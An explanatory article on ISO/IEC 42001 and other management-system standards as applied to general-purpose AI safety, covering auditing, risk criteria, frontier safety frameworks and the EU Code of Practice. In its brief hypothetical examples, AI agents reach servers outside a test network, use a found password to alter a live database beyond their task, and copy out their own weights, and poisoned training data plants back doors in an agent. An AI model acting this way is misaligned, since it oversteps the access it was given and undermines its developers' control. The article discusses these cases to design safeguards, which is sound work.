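# Management-system standards for general-purpose AI safety

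## What is a management-system standard?

A management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation assigns responsibilities, assesses its risks, acts on them, checks its own work and corrects mistakes. An outside auditor can inspect the organisation and certify that it meets those requirements. The best-known example is ISO 9001, which covers quality management. According to *ISO 9001:2026*, an announcement by the American National Standards Institute, over one million organisations in 189 countries use it. Other management-system standards cover food safety, information security, bribery and, since 2023, artificial intelligence.

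General-purpose AI means AI models, and systems built on them, that can do many different tasks, such as large language models and the agents that run on them. People could use such systems to make biological or chemical weapons, or to attack the computer networks that hospitals and power grids depend on. The systems could also act against their developers' intentions without anyone stopping them in time. A management-system standard aimed at these harms would apply to the developer, the organisation that trains a model and decides how to test and release it. It would set rules for the developer's conduct but not for the model itself, and most of the hopes and doubts about such a standard stem from this.

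### Four kinds of standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, defines a standard as a document that provides "rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or for their results" and that a recognised body has approved after reaching consensus. *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a presentation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes this definition to distinguish standards from the voluntary guidelines that government agencies issue on their own. The definition covers both activities and their results, and the main kinds of standard differ in which of the two they address.

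A product standard describes what a product must be like. For life jackets, the ISO 12402 series sets requirements such as how much buoyancy each class of jacket must provide. A test-method standard describes how to measure something, so that two laboratories testing the same jacket get the same result. It can leave open what result is good enough. A risk-management standard describes how to identify hazards, estimate how likely and how bad each one is, and decide which to act on. ISO 31000 is general enough that a sailing club could use it to decide whether beginners should go out in a strong wind.

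A management-system standard is broader than any of these. A caterer that follows ISO 22000, the food safety standard, must decide who is responsible for the cold room, train that person, keep temperature records, audit the records and fix any problems the audit finds. AI has counterparts to these standards. NIST lists work on performance metrics, testing (including red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) and ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management-system standard.

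The directives that bind ISO's committees define a management system as the interacting elements with which an organisation establishes policies, objectives, and processes to achieve those objectives (ISO, 2021). Under these directives, a management-system standard "shall not include" specifications for the organisation's products, test methods, or performance levels, which they explain as the setting of limits. An ISO committee could therefore require a developer to choose a limit on dangerous capabilities and test its models against it, but on a plain reading of the rule, the committee could not write the limit itself into the management-system standard. Someone would have to publish the limit elsewhere, in a product standard or in law.

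Some management-system standards (MSS) contain requirements and others only advice. ISO's *What’s the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* calls the first kind Type A and the second Type B, and an organisation can obtain certification only against a Type A standard. ISO's long list of Type A standards includes ones for adventure tourism, sustainable cocoa and biorisk in laboratories. Others on the list add requirements for one industry to a general standard. For example, ISO 19443 adds requirements to ISO 9001 for suppliers to the nuclear sector.

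### The shared structure, and one cracked buckle

ISO requires its committees to give every new Type A standard the same "harmonised structure", with identical clause numbers, clause titles and core wording, so a firm can run one management system for several standards at once. The main content is in clauses 4 to 10. *What is a high level structure*, an explainer from the certification company DQS, lists these as context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement.

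A firm makes life jackets. Three customers have sent jackets back because the plastic buckle cracked after a winter in an unheated boathouse.

Clause 4, on context, requires the firm to identify the circumstances and people that matter to its purpose. The firm notes that customers store jackets in the cold, that one supplier makes all the buckles, and that the law regulates safety equipment. Clause 5 covers leadership. The director signs a policy that no doubtful jacket ships, whatever the delivery date, and puts the production manager in charge of buckles. Under clause 6, on planning, the firm rates a cracked buckle as rare but possibly fatal, sets a target of fewer than one buckle complaint per 10,000 jackets, and decides to test every delivery of buckles. Clause 7, on support, covers the means to carry out the plan. The firm buys a freezer and a pull gauge, writes a procedure, and trains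 an inspector. Clause 8, on operation, covers the daily work. The inspector freezes ten buckles from each delivery, pulls on them, and sends the whole delivery back if one breaks.

Clause 9, performance evaluation, requires the firm to check whether the system works. The firm counts complaints, and an internal auditor, in this case a colleague from another department, reads the test log and finds two deliveries in March with no entry. The managers discuss the gap at their regular review. Under clause 10, improvement, the firm records the gap as a nonconformity, looks for the cause, and finds that the inspector was on holiday and nobody else knew how to do the test. It tests buckles from the two missed deliveries, trains a second inspector, and some months later checks that the log has no new gaps.

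Quality managers call this loop plan-do-check-act. Planning is covered by clause 6, doing by clauses 7 and 8, checking by clause 9 and acting by clause 10, while context and leadership shape all four steps. DQS's *Definition of High Level Structure* places the cycle, and with it continuous improvement, in clauses 4 to 10 as a whole. The loop then repeats, so the firm uses what it learned in March in its next risk assessment, which now lists "only one person knows how to do this" as a separate hazard.

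### Who checks

The colleague who read the test log carried out a first-party audit, ISO's term for an internal audit. In a second-party audit, the auditor is an outside party, typically a customer. In a third-party audit, the auditor is an independent organisation, and only this kind of audit can lead to a certificate.

The independent organisation is a certification body, usually a company whose clients pay for its audits. ISO writes the standards but issues no certificates, and it does not let anyone use its logo in connection with certification. Accreditation bodies, typically one per country, check that certification bodies are competent. They have had a single global organisation since 1 January 2026, according to *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* by UKAS, the British accreditation body. Accreditation is optional. ISO points out that a certification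 body without it may still be reputable, but this means a certificate can come from a body whose competence nobody has assessed. In *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, an article for privacy professionals, Davies therefore advises firms that want an AI certificate to use a certification body registered with their national accreditation body.

Certification bodies follow their own standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1 (the IEC is ISO's sister organisation for electrical technology). The Philippine accreditation body's *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 + ISO/IEC 17021-3:2017* (2021) restates it as a series of questions, which show how certification works. In stage 1 of the first audit, the auditors read the firm's documents and judge whether it is ready. In stage 2, they visit the site and check whether the system works in practice by interviewing staff, watching the work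 and reading records. People who took no part in the audit then decide whether to grant the certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years, with surveillance audits in the first and second years and a recertification audit in the third.

The checklist shows the procedure's limits. The auditors agree the audit dates with the firm in advance. They examine only a sample of the evidence and must include a disclaimer saying so in their report. At the life-jacket firm, they might read the logs for January and June but not the one for March. The firm's customers don't get to read the report. Anyone can ask whether a certificate is valid and what it covers, but nearly everything else the auditors learn is confidential unless the firm agrees to release it or the law requires disclosure.

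When auditors find something wrong, they record a nonconformity, defined in a passage quoted by European Accreditation as "non-fulfilment of a requirement". A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's capability to achieve its intended results. Pragmatic Quality (2021), a quality manager's blog, gives a shorter rule, that a failure of the system is major and anything else is minor. Two missing entries in a test log would normally be minor, whereas a year without testing any buckles would be major. Several minor nonconformities on the same requirement may also amount to a major one, because together they may reveal a systemic failure, according to *Major nonconformity*, a glossary entry from ERA, the EU's railway agency.

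A nonconformity's grade determines what the firm must do before it gets a certificate. For a minor nonconformity, the certification body needs only to accept the firm's plan for fixing it. For a major one, it must verify that the fix worked, and if it cannot do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it must conduct stage 2 again. The firm can lose its certificate if a major nonconformity turns up later. The auditors must not suggest the cause or the remedy, because an auditor who designed the fix would be judging their own work at the next visit.

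### The concrete life jacket

Quality managers joke that a company could make life jackets out of concrete and still hold an ISO 9001 certificate, as long as every jacket matches the specification, the records are complete and someone answers the complaints.

The joke rests on how much say an organisation has over what its audited management system is for. *ISO/IEC 17021-1 Conformity Assessment*, from ANAB, a US accreditation body, describes certification as one way of providing assurance that an organisation "has implemented a system for the management of the relevant aspects" of its activities, products and services. In the shared wording of clause 4.1, as ISO gives it, the organisation itself determines which issues "are relevant to its purpose". The auditors then assess whether it can reasonably expect to achieve the objectives it has specified. Davies finds the same freedom in the AI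 management standard, which requires a firm to monitor and measure performance but lets it decide what to monitor and measure. The buckle firm chose its own sample of ten, pulling force and target of one complaint in 10,000. The audit might have gone just as smoothly if the firm had chosen a sample of two and a target of one complaint in 100.

The rules for certification bodies distinguish between certifying a management system and certifying a product. According to the *Assessment Checklist*, a certified firm may not refer to its certificate in a way that implies its products are certified, and it may not display the certification mark on a product where buyers could take it for a sign of product conformity. SECUMAR, a life-jacket maker that has held a quality certificate since 1994, appropriately limits its claim to the company itself. Its *Quality Management* web page tells consumers that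 the certificate shows the company has the right technical, organisational and staffing prerequisites in place.

The joke is somewhat unfair to ISO 9001. Auditors also evaluate whether the management system enables the firm to meet its legal and contractual obligations, although the audit does not establish that the firm complies with the law. In most markets, a concrete life jacket would also fail the product tests required before sale. For life jackets, the two kinds of standard work well together. The product standard requires jackets to float, and the management system gives some assurance that jackets made later will float as well as the one the laboratory tested.

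There is no agreed specification of a safe general-purpose AI model that a laboratory could test models against. After consulting industry and researchers, NIST sorted AI topics by how ready they are for standards. It counted terminology and the methods and metrics of testing as ready. Datasets for testing and conformity assessment (establishing whether a system meets a standard) needed more scientific work first. Interpretability and explainability, which concern why a model produces the output it does, needed "significant foundational work". Even where testing methods are ready for standards, they do not settle which results are safe enough.

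The best reason to be interested in management-system standards is that a committee can write one without knowing what a safe product looks like, as it would have to for a product standard. It needs to agree only on what a careful organisation does while it is still finding out: put someone in charge, search for hazards, test, keep records, and stop when the results are bad. These requirements can outlast a generation of models because they do not depend on which capabilities the committee foresaw. They also make the search for hazards the job of the developer, which knows its own models better than any committee does.

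The drawback is that the developer may search badly, or set itself an easy target and hit it every year. An auditor who checks a developer against its own objectives cannot correct a poor one, and ISO's ban on performance levels limits how far an ISO management-system standard could go in prescribing a better one. Such a standard could still regulate how the developer sets its objectives, for instance by requiring it to record the evidence for each limit and get the agreement of someone with no stake in the release date.

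## What does the existing AI management standard require, and what does it miss?

ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 AI management standard, lets an organisation set its own limits, as other management-system standards do. It also adds safety-relevant duties, such as assessing how an AI system could affect people outside the organisation. India adopted the text unchanged, so the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) contains the same requirements. The standard applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, whatever its size, so the same clauses cover a hotel that answers booking questions with a chatbot and the developer that trained the underlying model.

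### From policy to accepted risk

Under clause 5.2, top management must establish an AI policy that suits the organisation's purpose and provides a framework for setting objectives. The policy must commit the organisation to meeting applicable requirements and to continual improvement. The clause does not require the policy to mention safety. According to the guidance in Annex B, the policy should reflect business strategy, how much risk the organisation is willing to take, and the level of risk its AI systems pose.

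Clause 6.1 contains most of the requirements that bear on safety. The organisation must set risk criteria that help distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks, and define a risk assessment process that can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results" when repeated. For each risk, it must assess the potential consequences for itself, individuals and societies and, "where applicable", the realistic likelihood. It then uses these assessments to determine a level of risk, which it compares with its criteria.

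The standard defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad, and requires the organisation to identify risks that help or hinder it in achieving its AI objectives. A developer with purely commercial objectives might therefore start by listing threats to its sales. The standard addresses harm to outsiders partly through the duty to assess consequences for individuals and societies, and partly through a separate AI system impact assessment under clause 6.1.4. This assessment must cover deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse. Misuse matters a great deal for general-purpose models because harms such as an attack on a hospital's network fall outside their intended use. The organisation must document the result and consider it in the risk assessment, but can decide which outsiders may see it.

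Clause 6.1.3 then covers risk treatment. The organisation chooses controls, which are measures that lower a risk, and checks them against the list in Annex A to make sure it has not omitted any necessary ones. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including some and excluding others. The organisation may exclude a control because its own risk assessment found it unnecessary. Finally, designated managers approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk, which is what remains once the controls are in place. The clause does not explicitly require residual risk to meet the risk criteria, nor does it bar managers who want to release a product from accepting its risk themselves.

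Clause 8 requires the organisation to repeat the risk assessment at planned intervals or when significant changes are proposed or occur, but the standard does not define "significant". For example, letting an existing model browse the web and run code changes what it can do without retraining, and a developer and its auditor might well disagree about whether that change requires a new assessment.

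### The 38 controls

Annex A groups its 38 controls under nine headings, including policies, resources, data, the system's life cycle and relations with suppliers. An organisation does not have to use every control and can design its own.

Several of the standard's controls would be useful in any safety standard. The organisation must define how it will verify and validate a system, make sure it meets the appropriate requirements before deployment, and monitor it afterwards. It must keep event logs at least while the system is in use. It also needs a process through which people can report concerns. The guidance for that control is fairly demanding and covers anonymity or confidentiality, qualified staff with powers to investigate, escalation to management, and protection from reprisals.

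Twenty-five of the 38 controls require the organisation to document something, such as its data sources, design choices or testing criteria. These records would help accident investigators, but many of these controls set no minimum for the activity they record. None of the 38 mentions dangerous capabilities, testing by outsiders, isolating a system during tests, or the theft of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Clause 6.1.3 does require an organisation to identify any controls it needs beyond Annex A, so a careful developer would add controls for all of these, but a careless one would assess the risks as small and conclude that it needs no extra controls.

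### A lax limit, audited

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model would help untrained people plan a biological attack. It gives 20 volunteers with no background in biology an hour each with the model, and biologists grade their plans. Under the developer's criterion, the risk is acceptable if fewer than half produce a workable plan. Seven do, so the developer records the result, a vice-president accepts the residual risk, and the model goes on sale the following week.

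Most people would not want a model on the market if it could get seven out of 20 beginners that far. But the auditor can fail the developer only by finding a requirement the developer did not meet.

| Clause | The auditor can record a nonconformity if | The auditor has no clear ground if |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1.1, risk criteria | the developer has no criterion, or one too vague to separate acceptable from unacceptable risks | the criterion is clear but lax |
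| 6.1.2, risk assessment | the file covers harm to the developer but not to society, or a repeat of the test would give results that nobody could compare | the developer rates the risk as acceptable because seven is less than ten |
| 6.1.3, risk treatment | there is no statement of applicability, no reason for an excluded control, or no management approval | the vice-president accepts a large residual risk |
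| 6.1.4, impact assessment | the assessment leaves out foreseeable misuse | the developer considered deaths from misuse and released the model anyway |
| 8.2, repeat assessment | the developer changed the model significantly and did not reassess it | the developer planned long intervals between assessments and kept to them |
| 9.2, internal audit | the person who ran the test also audited it | an impartial colleague checked the test against the developer's own criterion |

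The word "valid" in clause 6.1.2 gives a determined auditor the most scope to object. A real attacker would have months with the model, so the auditor could argue that a one-hour test does not measure the risk. But this objection applies only to the test, and the developer could answer it by giving the volunteers a month and raising its limit to 15 in 20.

An outside rule would help more. If a law or a customer's contract set the limit at one in 20, that limit would be an applicable requirement, and the developer's policy would have to include a commitment to meet it. The auditor could then compare the developer's criterion with a limit the developer did not write.

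A stricter developer could do worse in the audit. Suppose a competitor runs the same test with a limit of one in 20, finds two workable plans and releases its model anyway. Its model is safer on this measure, but the release broke the competitor's own criterion, and an auditor could record that as a nonconformity. A developer that wants a clean audit therefore has a reason to choose a limit it is sure to meet.

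### What a certificate covers

A certificate covers only the part of the organisation within its scope, and under clause 4.3 the organisation determines that scope itself. If the scope is one division, "top management" in the standard means the people who run that division. A developer could therefore certify the team that operates its chatbot and leave out the team that trains its models. Amazon Web Services announced a certificate in November 2024 that covered four named services, including Bedrock, through which customers use models from several developers. Anthropic announced its own in January 2025. Anyone who relies on such a certificate should check whether its scope statement includes the training and internal testing of models, because some of the worst accidents could happen before release.

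ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, in addition to the general rules of ISO/IEC 17021-1. Auditors who know the field would be more likely to notice that an hour is too short for the biology test. But they would still be auditing against 42001 and would have no more authority than other auditors to reject the limit of ten in 20.

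### The European standard

The EU now has a management-system standard for AI with legal effect, EN 18286 (prEN 18286 in draft), which sets requirements for a quality management system under the EU's AI Act. CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies, adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October after the European Commission published a decision on it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). This made it a harmonised standard, so a company that follows it can claim a legal presumption of compliance with the matching part of the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard published in support of the Act.

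The standard has little direct relevance to the developer in the example. It is meant primarily for organisations that put high-risk AI systems on the market (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026, abstract). The Act treats a system as high-risk because of its use, such as in recruitment, education or border management. The duties for these uses begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI safety components in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028 (Mondaq, *EU AI Act News*, 2026). General-purpose models have a separate Code of Practice, under which developers must allocate responsibility for risk oversight, ownership, support and assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026).

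### Risk standards and frontier safety frameworks

Developers have written their own rules in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that link dangerous capabilities to safeguards. METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea in 2023, surveyed 12 of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, 11 cover the security of model weights, and eight give conditions under which the developer would halt development. Annex A of 42001 does not cover any of these three subjects.

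*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) found that the frameworks also have gaps. It compared those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with two main risk-management standards: ISO 31000, the general one, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI. The paper did not examine 42001 in detail, but its findings are still relevant because 42001 refers its users to 23894 for guidance on managing risk.

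**Thresholds.** A framework names the capability that triggers action. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, as METR quotes it, is a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's lowest biology threshold uses a baseline without generative AI, so the two companies could test the same model and disagree about how much it adds. The risk standards advise the organisation on how to build its criteria, for instance by deciding how to measure consequences and account for several risks that occur together, but they do not name any capabilities. They also emphasise justifying the criteria, and Ziosi and colleagues found little justification in the frameworks. Anthropic was among the most explicit, explaining that it had loosely modelled its safety levels on the US government's levels for handling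 dangerous biological materials.

**Severity and likelihood.** Aviation limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours, which specifies both severity and likelihood. Frontier thresholds mostly describe a catastrophe in words, and the frameworks rarely explain how likely it becomes once a model reaches the threshold. It is also unclear whether different tiers in one framework represent comparable levels of risk. The criticism is fair, but it may ask for more than developers can deliver, because nobody has data on attacks planned with AI comparable to the decades of flights that aviation engineers use to estimate failure rates. A developer could at least write down its estimate and how unsure it is, so that an auditor could check them.

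The companies' frameworks cover incident reporting better than the ISO standards do. Microsoft uses its reporting channels for serious incidents, and Anthropic's security standard includes incident procedures, whereas neither ISO 31000 nor ISO/IEC 23894 explicitly addresses the subject. ISO/IEC 42001 does somewhat better, with controls that include a way for outsiders to report adverse impacts and a plan for telling users about incidents. For reporting to anyone else, it only requires the organisation to determine and document its obligations.

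**Outside testing.** OpenAI's framework mentions third-party evaluations and stress-testing, while Anthropic's and Microsoft's refer to input from outside experts, who may have much less access to the model. The risk standards rarely include outside testing. Certification does not make up for this, because auditors may never test the model.

**Residual risk.** Under ISO 31000, an organisation treats a risk, checks whether the treatment worked, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and treats it again if not. Only some frameworks mention this residual risk. Meta assesses it before deciding on release, and Microsoft considers whether the model's marginal benefits outweigh it. The outcome of Microsoft's approach depends on how the company values its own product, so Ziosi and colleagues sensibly recommend that a future standard clarify how developers weigh residual risk against benefits.

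The frameworks also change much faster than the standards, which ISO reviews every five years. The comparison used version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. By December 2025, METR was quoting version 3.0, which has thresholds for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). Frequent revision helps a framework keep up with new models, but it also makes commitments easy to withdraw. METR counted eight frameworks with conditions for halting development, including an Anthropic policy. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had rewritten that policy that month and dropped its pledge to pause whenever safeguards fall short.

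### The Berkeley profile

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have tried to combine the two approaches. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, took ISO/IEC 23894 and NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and worked out what a developer of large general-purpose models should do under each heading. (A profile, in this sense, adapts general guidance to one kind of user.)

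The profile sets nine steps as the minimum. They include looking for foreseeable misuse and for ways a model could lead to catastrophe, using red teams, and tracking important risks even when nobody can measure them yet. The developer is supposed to check all nine steps whenever it decides whether to go ahead with a major stage of development or deployment. This is more specific than 42001, which requires a deployment plan but does not tie risk assessment to decisions about whether to start or continue training.

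The profile advises developers to base their unacceptable-risk thresholds on more than their own tolerance and to consider "broadly recognized notions of unacceptable risks" to users, communities and society. The thresholds should rule out any substantial probability of a catastrophic outcome without adequate safeguards. The profile also follows NIST in recommending that, when catastrophic risks are present, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the developer can manage them. A lax developer that tolerated seven workable attack plans from 20 beginners would find it hard to claim that it had followed this advice.

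Nobody could easily prove that it had not, however, because the profile sets no number for "substantial" and is voluntary guidance with no certificate. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that best practices for developers are at an early stage and that they relied in part on their own judgment. They also leave out some things a developer would need to manage, such as securing its networking equipment. The 2025 edition listed AI agents as a topic for later, and a separate profile for agents followed in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026).

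### Extend the standard or write another one?

The main argument for extending 42001 is that certification bodies already audit against it, and a certified developer could add new requirements to a system it already runs. ISO 19443, the nuclear supplement to ISO 9001, is a precedent. A supplement for general-purpose AI could require developers to test for named capabilities, protect model weights, admit outside testers and record the evidence for each risk criterion. It might also reach many countries quickly. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry for *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* shows that in November 2025 the standard itself entered the European enquiry stage, when national members comment on a draft.

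Those who favour a separate standard can point to EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC produced for the AI Act's quality-management rules instead of relying on 42001. The newsletter writer adamleonsmith calls it "home-grown" in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. 42001 is also an awkward place for rules that concern perhaps a few dozen developers, because it was written for every user of AI. *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, a Tech Policy Press article by members of the Berkeley team, calls for dedicated standards that contain evaluation procedures and criteria for unacceptable risk, and for governments to make these standards mandatory for developers.

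The two sides disagree more about limits than about process. A supplement to 42001 could close most of the gaps in process, and would probably be quicker because it could reuse the existing rules on document control and internal audit. But ISO's ban on performance levels would also apply to the supplement, so it could not set a limit that rules out the lax developer's ten in 20. Someone would have to set that limit in another document whether or not ISO extends 42001.

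## What would a safety standard for general-purpose AI contain?

A management-system standard has to list what a developer must do to stay within the limits on dangerous capabilities, even if a law or a product standard sets those limits. Most proposed requirements guard against one of four failures. Suppose a developer is training an agent to fix software bugs.

- People ignore a hazard. An engineer notices the agent trying to reach a server outside the test network, but the release is on Friday and she closes the ticket. Safety culture, the shared attitudes and habits that decide how much weight safety gets in daily choices, guards against this.
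- Outsiders steal or alter the model. A criminal group gets hold of an employee's password and copies the model weights, or plants training data that makes the agent leave back doors in the code it writes. This is the job of information security.
- The system acts beyond its bounds. The developer asks the agent to repair a test database, and it finds a password in a configuration file and changes the live database as well. Containment limits what the agent can reach or affect.
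- The system is hazardous in itself. Nobody makes a mistake or breaks in, but the agent has become so good at finding bugs that a customer could use it to attack a hospital. Safety by design removes or reduces the hazard in the model before anyone adds safeguards around it.

These four pillars are a way of sorting the proposals, and no published proposal seems to use exactly this division. The closest is *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024), which discusses information security, safety culture, emergency response and systems that are safe by design. It has no heading for containment, although the "kill switches" in its emergency plans would partly belong there. The Berkeley profile instead follows the four functions of NIST's framework (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), as its developers explain in Tech Policy Press. Those functions help a manager work out what to do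 next, but the four failures are more useful for working out what could still go wrong.

A committee would have to define safety by design before requiring it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term to mean centring user safety in a product's design and development, so a chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests might well qualify. Wasil and colleagues reserve "safe-by-design" for systems with formal guarantees based on mathematical or logical proofs, which would exclude practically every large model. Engineers use the term to mean removing or reducing the hazard first and then adding safeguards for whatever is left, a definition that falls between the other two.

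### Earlier lists of requirements

Wasil and colleagues would put the burden of proof on the developer. A regulator would choose the categories of risk and set a limit for each, and the developer would have to show that it stays below them. A developer could no longer decide for itself to tolerate, for example, nine workable attack plans from 20 beginners. The paper's illustrative limits are one in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and one in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock from automation.

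The paper doesn't specify a period for these odds. If the limit applied to each model, and ten developers each released four models a year, the yearly odds of a disaster could reach about one in 2,500. The nuclear limit that the paper cites does specify a period, requiring a reactor design to have an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years.

It would also be hard to show that a model stays below such a limit. Wasil and colleagues sort technical evidence by whether it comes from the model's outputs, its internals or its training process. They concede that research on internals had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and that formal guarantees for frontier systems were rare. In 2024 a developer could therefore have offered little beyond test results and a description of its own organisation, and it is hard to see how anyone could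 use those to show that a model meets a limit of one in 100,000.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) is an extensive catalogue for general-purpose AI, written so that committees could insert its entries directly into a standard. Using it would save a committee a lot of drafting, but the committee would still have to decide which measures to make mandatory. If it let developers exclude any measure they considered unnecessary, the standard would have the same weakness as Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001.

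Two surveys give some idea of which measures experts favour. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* surveyed experts from AI companies, academia and civil society in 2023, and 51 of the 92 contacted replied. Respondents rated their agreement with 50 statements about what companies trying to build human-level AI should do. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures drawn from the literature. Their fields ranged from AI safety and weapons of mass destruction to critical infrastructure, democratic processes and discrimination. They considered a broad range of the measures effective and technically feasible. Three stood out: sharing safety incident reports and security information, having third parties audit models before release, and assessing risks before release.

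Both surveys collected opinions, so neither can show that a measure prevents accidents. The samples were also small and not random. Forty-one of the 92 experts did not answer the 2023 survey, and those who did may have been keener on new rules. With 51 respondents, each person accounts for about two percentage points of a result. The 76 experts in the later survey would come to about 15 per field if divided evenly among the five, which is few for judging, say, whether audits would prevent attacks on power grids. A committee could still reasonably use the surveys to identify requirements that would meet little resistance from experts.

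The three measures most favoured in the later survey (risk assessment, outside checks and learning from incidents) each support all four pillars, as does most of what the EU expects from developers.

### The EU's ten commitments

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", meaning risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant to only a small number of providers. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects these companies to test and secure their models.

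The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, reproduces the text in its *Safety & Security Chapter*, along with a statement by the experts who chaired the drafting. Its *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) details the last commitment.

| Commitment | What the developer commits to do | Pillar |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | write a safety and security framework, follow it, and reassess it at least every 12 months once a model is on the market | none |
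| 2. Risk identification | identify systemic risks and develop scenarios for each | none |
| 3. Risk analysis | test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and monitor the model after release | none |
| 4. Risk acceptance | set criteria with a safety margin, and proceed only if the risks are acceptable | none |
| 5. Safety mitigations | choose measures such as filtering training data, training the model to refuse requests, or releasing it in stages | safety by design, and part of containment |
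| 6. Security mitigations | specify which attackers to defend against, including insiders, and protect the model from them | information security, and part of containment |
| 7. Model report | explain to the EU's AI Office why the risks are acceptable | none |
| 8. Responsibilities | assign responsibility for risks, provide resources and promote a healthy risk culture | safety culture |
| 9. Serious incidents | track, investigate and report them | none |
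| 10. Records | keep records for at least ten years and publish summaries where this is needed to reduce risks | none |

Seven of the ten commitments don't fit any of the four pillars. Together they are a fuller version of the plan-do-check-act loop in every management-system standard, with documentation that a regulator also reads. A safety standard would therefore need both the four pillars and a common core for assessing, deciding, recording and reporting. Emergency response, which Wasil and colleagues treat separately, would fit in that core.

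The core is stricter than the equivalent clauses of ISO/IEC 42001. Under the Code, the developer still writes its own risk tiers, but it must define them in measurable terms, include at least one tier the model has not reached, and justify how the tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework within five business days of its confirmation. An official there could question a limit of ten in 20, which a 42001 auditor could not.

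The rules on outside testing are also firmer. Developers must give an adequate number of outside testers free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safety measures, unless the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed assessment. Developers normally cannot delay publication of the testers' findings by more than 30 business days.

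The Code's deadlines for incident reports depend on the harm. A developer has two days to report that its model was involved in seriously disrupting critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each deadline is counted from when the developer learns of the model's involvement, so a developer that rarely looks for incidents might have little to report. This is presumably why the Code also requires developers to check sources such as police reports, news coverage and incident databases.

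The Code covers containment only in part. Commitment 5 requires "appropriate" safety measures, including under attack, but none of its eight kinds of example concerns isolating a model during training or testing. Commitment 6 does address isolation. Its measures against insider threats also cover a model that copies out its own weights, and they list sandboxing (running the model in a closed-off environment) as a defence. But commitment 6 is about theft and unauthorised access or release, and an agent that never copies itself can still damage systems it can reach. The timing of assessments leaves a similar gap. A developer must run lighter tests at chosen points during development, but the full assessment is due only before the model goes on the market, or later if something undermines its conclusions. An agent could cause serious damage inside the developer's network months before the full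 assessment.

### Triggers and obligations

It would make little sense to apply all these requirements to a hotel's booking chatbot. Graded requirements avoid this by pairing a trigger, a condition that a system either meets or does not, with obligations that apply once the system meets it. A simple example is "if a model can copy itself to another computer without help, the developer must test it on an isolated network".

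The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) proposes five tiers. The first four depend on how many of three properties a system has to a high degree. Autonomy means it can carry out many-step tasks or take complex actions without much human oversight. Generality means it has a wide range of uses, including tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. Intelligence means it matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

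A developer whose system has none of these properties would have no obligations. With one, national authorities would audit the system before deployment. With two, the developer would have to register before training, and the authorities would have to approve an assessment showing that the risk of major harm is below a set level. With all three, the developer would need approval of its safety and security plan before training. Before deployment, it would also need formal verification that the system meets its specifications, including one for a kill switch that nobody can remove. The top tier covers systems that use more than 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of computing) in training, or more than 10^20 per second when running. The institute would prohibit these systems until countries agree to lift the cap.

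The count is attractively simple, but it produces some odd results. It puts AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, in the same tier as GPT-3, an early language model that was general but often wrong. A narrow model that designed viruses better than any expert would also be in that tier, and its developer would face only an audit. The institute judged that OpenAI's o3 model has two of the three properties, so an agent that used o3 to carry out long tasks on its own would presumably have all three. Its developer would have to supply the kind of proof that Wasil and colleagues found to be rare. The fourth tier would be close to a ban for now, though the institute expects AI to make such proofs much easier by writing code that humans can formally verify.

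A standard could use compute, capability or use as its trigger, and each goes wrong in its own way.

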